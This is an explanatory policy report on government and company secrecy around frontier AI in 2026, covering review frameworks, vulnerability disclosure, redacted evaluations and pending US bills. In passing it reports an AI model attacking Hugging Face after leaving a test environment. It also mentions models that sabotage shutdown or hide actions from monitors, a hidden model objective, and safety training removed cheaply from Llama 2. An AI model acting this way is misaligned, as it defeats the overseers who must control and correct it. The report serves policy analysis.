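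In October, two more Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) confirms that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it does not appear to have been published since. At the start of December 2026, companies that had read it therefore knew more about the rules than most of the people the rules are supposed to protect.

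### What secrecy protects

Publishing a threshold could show attackers which models the government considers dangerous, and so which are most worth stealing or jailbreaking. It could also let a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. If the test is imperfect, the developer could lower the score while leaving most of the danger in place. Only a perfect test would ensure that a lower score meant a less dangerous model.

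The test questions need even more protection. If they leaked, a company could train a model on the answers or train it to fail the test. Questions about unrepaired flaws in real software would also show readers how to attack that software. Details of a new jailbreak need the same protection until the developer has fixed it.

Early access for selected partners can also help defenders. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, attackers will soon have similar tools, and an extra month gives a hospital or a bank time to find and fix its weak points. Early access works only if repairs keep up, and so far they have lagged.

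None of these reasons justifies keeping the whole framework secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who signs the decision, how the government chooses partners or where a company can complain. The coalition accepted that officials might keep some parts secret and asked mainly for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The government could publish the procedure and keep the questions and the exact passing score in a classified annex.

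### What secrecy costs

A company that doesn't know the standard has little basis for contesting an adverse decision. The order creates no appeal and expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The unpublished framework may include a way to request reconsideration, but a small company that had never seen the framework might not know it could ask.

Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, which signed the coalition's letter, imagines officials giving only one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened. But by June the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models but not others that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things.

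That does not prove that Commerce singled out Anthropic. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to delay a model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within 18 days. Officials may also have worried about an ability that other models lacked. Published criteria would let outsiders test these explanations. Without them, Commerce cannot easily show that it acted fairly, even if it did.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company can plan its releases around rules it has read and have staff talk regularly with officials. The leaked exemption weakens this argument for developers of open models, because they would not have to go through the review. The argument remains strong for a start-up that keeps its weights private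 and is approaching the frontier, because it might learn where the threshold is only after crossing it.

The exemption also limits what the review can achieve. Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could already do some of what alarmed officials in June. The senators fear that unpredictable restrictions will drive customers to such models. They note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but shares can rise for many reasons. Their stronger evidence is that a company attacked by OpenAI's models in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing to help.

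The most serious concern about official misuse may be the NSA's double role. Its director helps decide which models are dangerous hacking tools, while the agency itself hacks foreign networks, reportedly using Mythos. To judge how dangerous a model is, a tester has to learn what it can do to an enemy's computers. With up to 30 days of access before anyone else, the agency could collect software flaws that no defender has had a chance to find. It also helps run a clearinghouse for repairing flaws, set up under the same order, but it can't exploit a flaw for long after reporting it there.

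The framework might forbid the NSA from using a model under review for its own operations. The order calls for "use" requirements when companies hand over their models, and these could limit the government to testing, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, which tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a model under review in this way. If it did, the evidence would probably be classified, and the company's nondisclosure terms might also prevent its employees from disclosing it.

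### How the European Union does it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes much more of the process public. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

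Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it. The office must give the legal basis, reasons and deadline for each demand. If the results raise serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the decision in court.

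These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work. They also have weaknesses that the American approach avoids. The amount of computing is a crude guide to danger, since a small model trained for hacking could be better at it than a larger general one. The Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. A formal evaluation may also be too slow if criminals are already using a dangerous jailbreak, whereas Commerce needed only one letter to act within hours.

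But the Act shows that a government can publish a threshold, explain its decisions and allow appeals without publishing its test questions. The AI Office doesn't spy on anyone, so it has less reason than the NSA to exploit early knowledge of a model's hacking skill. However, the Act does not solve the problem of official misuse, because it excludes AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

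### Is this licensing in all but name?

In June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not serve Americans without risking a violation. The requirement was temporary, applied to only one company, and was not based on a general rule.

The voluntary review is a less clear case of licensing. A licensing system requires permission before release and penalises companies that go ahead without it, and Executive Order 14409 does neither. But in July a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler, who heads the export-control agency BIS, replied that it had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models and that companies were now aware of this, according to S&P Global. His reply makes the review much less voluntary for any company that keeps its weights private.

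The Center for American Progress is therefore largely right to call the system de facto licensing, at least for the few American companies with the strongest closed models. The description fits poorly elsewhere, because developers of open weights are reportedly exempt and the benchmark covers only cyber capability. The evidence of pressure also comes from only two cases in one month, before the framework was finished. If a company declined the review, released a covered model and suffered no retaliation, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary. The threat might also fail in court, because it is very doubtful that using a model remotely is an export. But Anthropic complied within hours, and a company that expects to lose customers every day may prefer settling quickly to winning a lawsuit a year later.

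This system differs from ordinary licensing mainly in giving companies and the public fewer protections. Under a normal licensing law, applicants know what they have to prove, get a decision by a deadline and can appeal. Anthropic itself wants a transparent and fair law that lets the government block unsafe releases, and several bills in Congress would create such a process. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except a private directive to one company. Officials who face a dangerous model without a proper law for it will probably use whatever power they can find, which will set a precedent for the next administration.

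## What AI companies withhold by their own choice

Two months before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic chose on its own to keep another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Companies themselves make most decisions about releasing AI work, and outsiders rarely learn what other options they considered.

Before releasing a new model, a company usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and compares the results with thresholds in its own safety policy. Senior managers can then release the model to everyone with safeguards, delay it, offer it only to vetted users or keep it for internal use. They also decide what to publish about the model, and may redact parts of a report. Earlier in development, engineers can remove dangerous material from the training data, and they have to guard the weights from the day training begins.

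The managers who decide what a company withholds are also responsible for its income, which can bias them toward release or secrecy. Releasing a model brings in customers, while keeping a method secret holds back competitors.

### From GPT-2 to vetted users

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early case. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and let four research institutions study the larger versions early. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against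 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full version seemed to add little danger.

It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. The absence of misuse could mean the staged release worked or OpenAI had overestimated GPT-2. The delay achieved less after August, when the two Brown students published their copy.

A staged release ends with the weights available to everyone. OpenAI instead kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 and let customers send prompts to its servers, so it could monitor use, cut off abusers and charge for each request. Meta tried a compromise in February 2023, sending the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online. Vetting recipients is a weak way to protect model weights, because one careless recipient can release them to everyone.

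### Protecting weights against theft

Restricted access also fails if someone steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 kinds of attack, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws. It also defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states even when theft is a top priority for them. Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level, which may make them more dependent on those agencies.

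Because model weights are large, limiting the rate of outgoing traffic makes them slower to steal. If the weights fill one terabyte and the company caps outgoing data at one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy them, and someone might notice in that time. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, but its policy did not require that level of security to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

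### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) says Anthropic also promised $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations for open-source security. It later gave access to 150 more organisations. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its programmes in October to create three tiers of access.

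In its first weeks the project turned up more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can follow only part of the work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own products without anything appearing in Anthropic's public records. Those records cover open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

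| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

On these figures, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, so the share fixed would be about 4%. Both counts use Anthropic's update of 2 November, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Garrity also compares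 the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair to maintainers because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

The backlog is growing on either count. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, listed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as fixed, or 6%. If Anthropic's figure of 629 measures the same thing, the share fixed has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled to about 4,460.

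A shortage of people slows the work, both at Anthropic and among the maintainers. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage quoted by longform.social. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 candidates but reviewed only about 6,000. The new service shifts the checking to maintainers, who can request a scan and review the results themselves. Early results are mixed. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones. That is a far lower share than the 94% that outside firms confirmed, though curl is only one project.

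Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could credit Anthropic with finding. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because maintainers heard about the flaws before attackers did, so it isn't strong evidence against restricting access.

Anthropic also holds nearly 33,000 candidate flaws that it has not reported to maintainers. Many are probably false alarms or duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it knows many others are real and has lacked the capacity to report them. A thief or a spy agency would find such a list very useful. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused it.

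Anthropic has given outsiders a way to check some of what it withholds later. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details without revealing them. When the details come out, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has altered them. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of disclosing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. But outsiders can't tell from the hashes whether the list is complete, and the dates beside them come from Anthropic's own records. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that something was "fishy" about the project's early figures, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

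### Leaving a skill out of open weights

A developer who wants to publish weights can try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

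The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous one. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product. Moonshot seems to have lost little by its caution. Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

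Filtering may work better in biology, where an attacker depends more on specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with a search engine could get around part of the protection.

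### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and internal metrics on training, and let it interview staff. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

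*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis bears on whether the speed-up will continue, which is probably what the public most needs to know. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Outsiders still learned a good deal, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions. Readers can argue with that estimate, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement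 that AI caused most of the speed-up, because they can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations.

METR also saw the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. It is hard to see how that caveat would have helped a rival. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also disagreed publicly with the company in May, when it found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

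Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that even if there was a case for not publishing the material, Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

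### Telling safety from commerce

Anthropic could have given the same explanation whether it feared a dangerous race or a loss of market share, because if rivals learned a faster way to build AI, the race would speed up and the company would lose its lead. Outsiders can't inspect the missing text to see which concern fits it better, and both may be sincere. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

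Three questions help to tell whether a company is keeping a secret for safety or for another reason. The first is whether it can show the secret to vetted outsiders who promise confidentiality, which is usually possible when the safety concern is genuine. The second is whether it can name the danger and say when the secrecy will end. The third is whether rivals or attackers already know the secret, because keeping it from everyone else then does little for safety.

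| Withheld material | Have vetted outsiders seen it? | Reason and end date | Do others already know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | Yes, four research institutions | Misuse; no fixed date, but OpenAI released it after nine months | Two students had made a copy by August |
| Glasswing's unpatched flaws | Six security firms see the ones they review | Attacks on unpatched software; 90 days, or about 45 after a patch | Perhaps some; the ledger marks over 1,600 findings as duplicates |
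| Evidence in METR's assessment | METR has; Parliament has not | Helping other developers go faster; no public end date | Unknown |

Glasswing's flaws look most like a secret kept for safety. The evidence from METR's assessment is harder to classify, and Anthropic could make its case for withholding it more convincing by naming a date or event after which it would publish. Openly citing commercial reasons is also better than making a doubtful appeal to safety. METR (2026) examined five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, and METR thought this label appropriate. METR also asked whether each redaction struck a fair balance with the public interest and whether it affected any disagreement between METR and the company.

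A company can still pass these tests selectively, because it chooses which outsiders to admit. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. Some information, such as instructions for making a deadly virus, stays dangerous indefinitely. Rivals also keep secrets, so it may be impossible to tell what they already know.

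### The argument over open weights

Open-weight developers and many academic researchers think companies withhold too much. Someone with the weights can study how a model works inside, test it without its maker's permission, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. Users can also keep their data on their own computers, and they don't lose the model when a company or a government withdraws it, as Fable 5's customers lost theirs in June. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with more computing power can use them to hold off smaller attackers.

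*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics often use the wrong comparison, and that an open model should count as dangerous only to the extent that it helps attackers do more than they already could with search engines, closed models and other tools. The paper found that existing research rarely measured this extra risk.

Their standard favours publication when a similar model is already available, but much less so for frontier models. The first company to publish the weights of a model like Mythos would give criminals and spy agencies an ability that many of them lacked, and it could not recall the files if it had misjudged the danger. Safeguards trained into the model would not last long. Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

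When the danger is uncertain, a company has good reason to wait, because it can still publish later. But nobody can undo the break-ins that defenders would have prevented in the meantime with a better model. Waiting also gains little time if Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, as Stamos and other security leaders argued in June. In Glasswing's first seven months, maintainers patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

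## Rules and outside checks on developers and government users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot made most of those decisions under policies they wrote themselves, but legislatures have begun setting rules for the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require big AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They barely regulate what a government does with a model after buying it.

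### What developers have to report

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and one that escapes its developer's control. Companies must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

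Besides disclosure, the EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, to reduce the risks, and to protect the weights from theft.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same companies | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
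| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

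For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. California also exempts the incident reports from its public records law. A third state measure, Illinois's SB 315, stands out because it requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a state has little power to regulate federal agencies. If a company learned that an agency was using its model to compile files on a million Americans, it would have nothing to report to California because nobody would have died.

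### Where the rules stop for governments

The EU AI Act restricts ordinary government uses of AI. For example, it bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child. But it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by the state or by private contractors. If a police force later uses an exempt system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies.

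EU governments had a legal reason for this, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The danger is that a government can describe the monitoring of protesters as national security work. Even then, other laws still apply. In 2021, after a case that took almost eight years, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government authorised it.

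In the United States, most rules written specifically for government AI are policies that a president can withdraw. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The White House budget office's current rules on high-impact AI exclude national security systems and let agencies decide what counts as high-impact, as DHS did with ELITE. Older statutes are harder to get around, since wiretapping an American without legal authority is a crime even if a presidential memo permits it. But they put far fewer limits on analysing data that an agency has bought.

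Congress has considered filling both gaps. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a law to stop the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to put limits in the 2027 defence bill. That bill is a good place for them because Congress passes a defence bill every year. On data purchases, the House voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have made agencies get a court order for data they now buy. The Senate never voted on it.

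At the start of December 2026, Congress was still working on the defence bill and had passed no general law on frontier AI. The main proposals for regulating developers were all still bills or outlines. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages.

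The duties would increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit. A company with $10 billion of spending and revenue above $5 billion would have to hire an independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. Most violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

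Giving verifiers a right of access would be a real change, because Anthropic chose what to show METR this autumn. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence from the published assessment. The FRONTIER Act would still let companies redact what they publish, so the verifier would learn much more than the public.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Congress would receive every order, which would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

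Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce took Fable 5 off the market in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might get around that by giving another reason. Commerce based its June letter partly on fears about foreign military intelligence, and it could argue that such a letter is ordinary export control.

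The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity, so it wouldn't require anyone to look for misuse by an agency that claims to be acting lawfully. Verifiers would have to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, but the bill's licensing rules don't require similar proof that they are independent of the government. An appointee of the commerce secretary would license them and could revoke their licences, so a verifier that embarrassed the administration would have reason to worry about its licence.

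*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, but developers may still pay the auditors. The same arrangement in financial auditing has sometimes made auditors slow to displease a client. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry thought the earlier draft's audits and data-sharing too aggressive. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI backs the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require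 independent audits of AI models*.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law it means. Companies would face one set of rules instead of several, but states could not respond with stronger rules if a later administration enforced the federal ones weakly. The bill partly offsets this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue for penalties.

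Leicht calls the FRONTIER Act the best idea in this Congress. He would rather Congress pass it soon than wait for a better version, because the executive branch keeps accumulating power over AI. He cites the Patriot Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of September 2001, as a warning against waiting for a crisis to legislate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after the news that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

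After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths by unintended conduct. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

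The bill might not cover the break-in that drew attention to it. Its definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI said the attack occurred during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Because the bill is meant for emergencies, its text should settle that question in advance.

Another clause, more relevant to official misuse, would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could order such suspensions if they were proportionate. The secretary could use this power against a hacker, but could also abuse it to cut off a newspaper or a political campaign. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes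 that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use it and when that would be justified. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so and exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from public records laws.

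In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, points out that no law guarantees a company can shut down a malfunctioning model. The bill has no exception for copies on classified networks. That conflicts with NSPM-11's demand that no company be able to switch off military AI, so Congress would have to decide which rule applies there.

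### A ban on superintelligence and Amodei's plan

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would go much further. They say it would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also forbid systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules in place. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

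A ban that covered everyone would bind the Pentagon as well as OpenAI, which neither of the other bills attempts. But US courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so a ban meant to stop an AI-assisted coup should name federal agencies. The definition is also very broad. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI already in use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the bill's likely support as unclear.

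Anthropic's Amodei wants to slow AI development without a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and can help write the tests. But parts of the plan would also hurt the leading companies. A waiting period would apply first to whoever had the strongest model and give slower rivals time to catch up. The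 charge would be most convincing if the law covered small developers or let the leading companies choose their own evaluators.

Letting the government block training creates a different problem. An official could threaten to stop a company's next model unless the company accepted a lawful-use clause, and the Pentagon has already threatened Anthropic over contract terms. Time limits, published reasons and an appeal to a court, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make this harder.

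### Who can look inside secret programmes

All these proposals regulate companies. If an agency misuses a model in secret, the people who can find out are mostly judges, inspectors general and members of Congress with access to intelligence.

Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can read classified files, subpoena witnesses and cut a programme's funding. But they depend on the agencies to tell them what exists, and they can rarely tell anyone else. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not. Wyden knew about the phone-records programme but could not contradict him without revealing classified information. The public learned of the programme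 that June from Edward Snowden's leak.

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and can usually read its secret records, interview its staff and subpoena documents from its contractors, so the office is best placed to examine something like the risk scores in Claude Gov. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters if national security requires it, though Congress must then be told. Presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

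Unlike either of these, judges can order an agency to stop. But it is hard to get a case before them. The special court that oversees Section 702 usually hears only from the government. In ordinary courts, people who suspect that an agency is watching them have to show that it is. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. Even someone with proof may lose if the government persuades the judge that the case would expose state secrets.

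The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examined Section 702 in 2014, was rare in that it both had access to secrets and regularly published its findings. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving too few members to open new investigations.

In a Lawfare interview about her book on secret AI, Deeks discussed how some agencies, and some people within them, see more of what goes on than others. A committee may know that a programme exists while only a few technicians know what the model does day to day, so oversight depends heavily on whether those technicians can safely talk.

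### What an engineer on a classified network may disclose

Suppose an AI company's engineer works inside an intelligence agency and has a Top Secret clearance. She finds that officials are using her company's model to read the intercepted messages of American journalists without legal authority. The government has classified everything about the system.

| Whom she could tell | Does federal law protect her? |
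|---|---|
| The agency's inspector general | Yes |
| The agency's head, or an official chosen to receive such reports | Yes |
| The House or Senate intelligence committee, or one of its members | Yes, if she uses a secure and lawful route |
| Her own representative, who sits on neither committee | Probably not |
| Her manager at the company, who has no clearance | No, and sharing the secret could be a crime |
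| A journalist, or an outside evaluator such as METR | No, and she could go to prison |

A whistleblower's usual route to Congress starts with the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the whistleblower may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on how to do so securely. The people accused in the complaint may therefore learn of it before Congress does.

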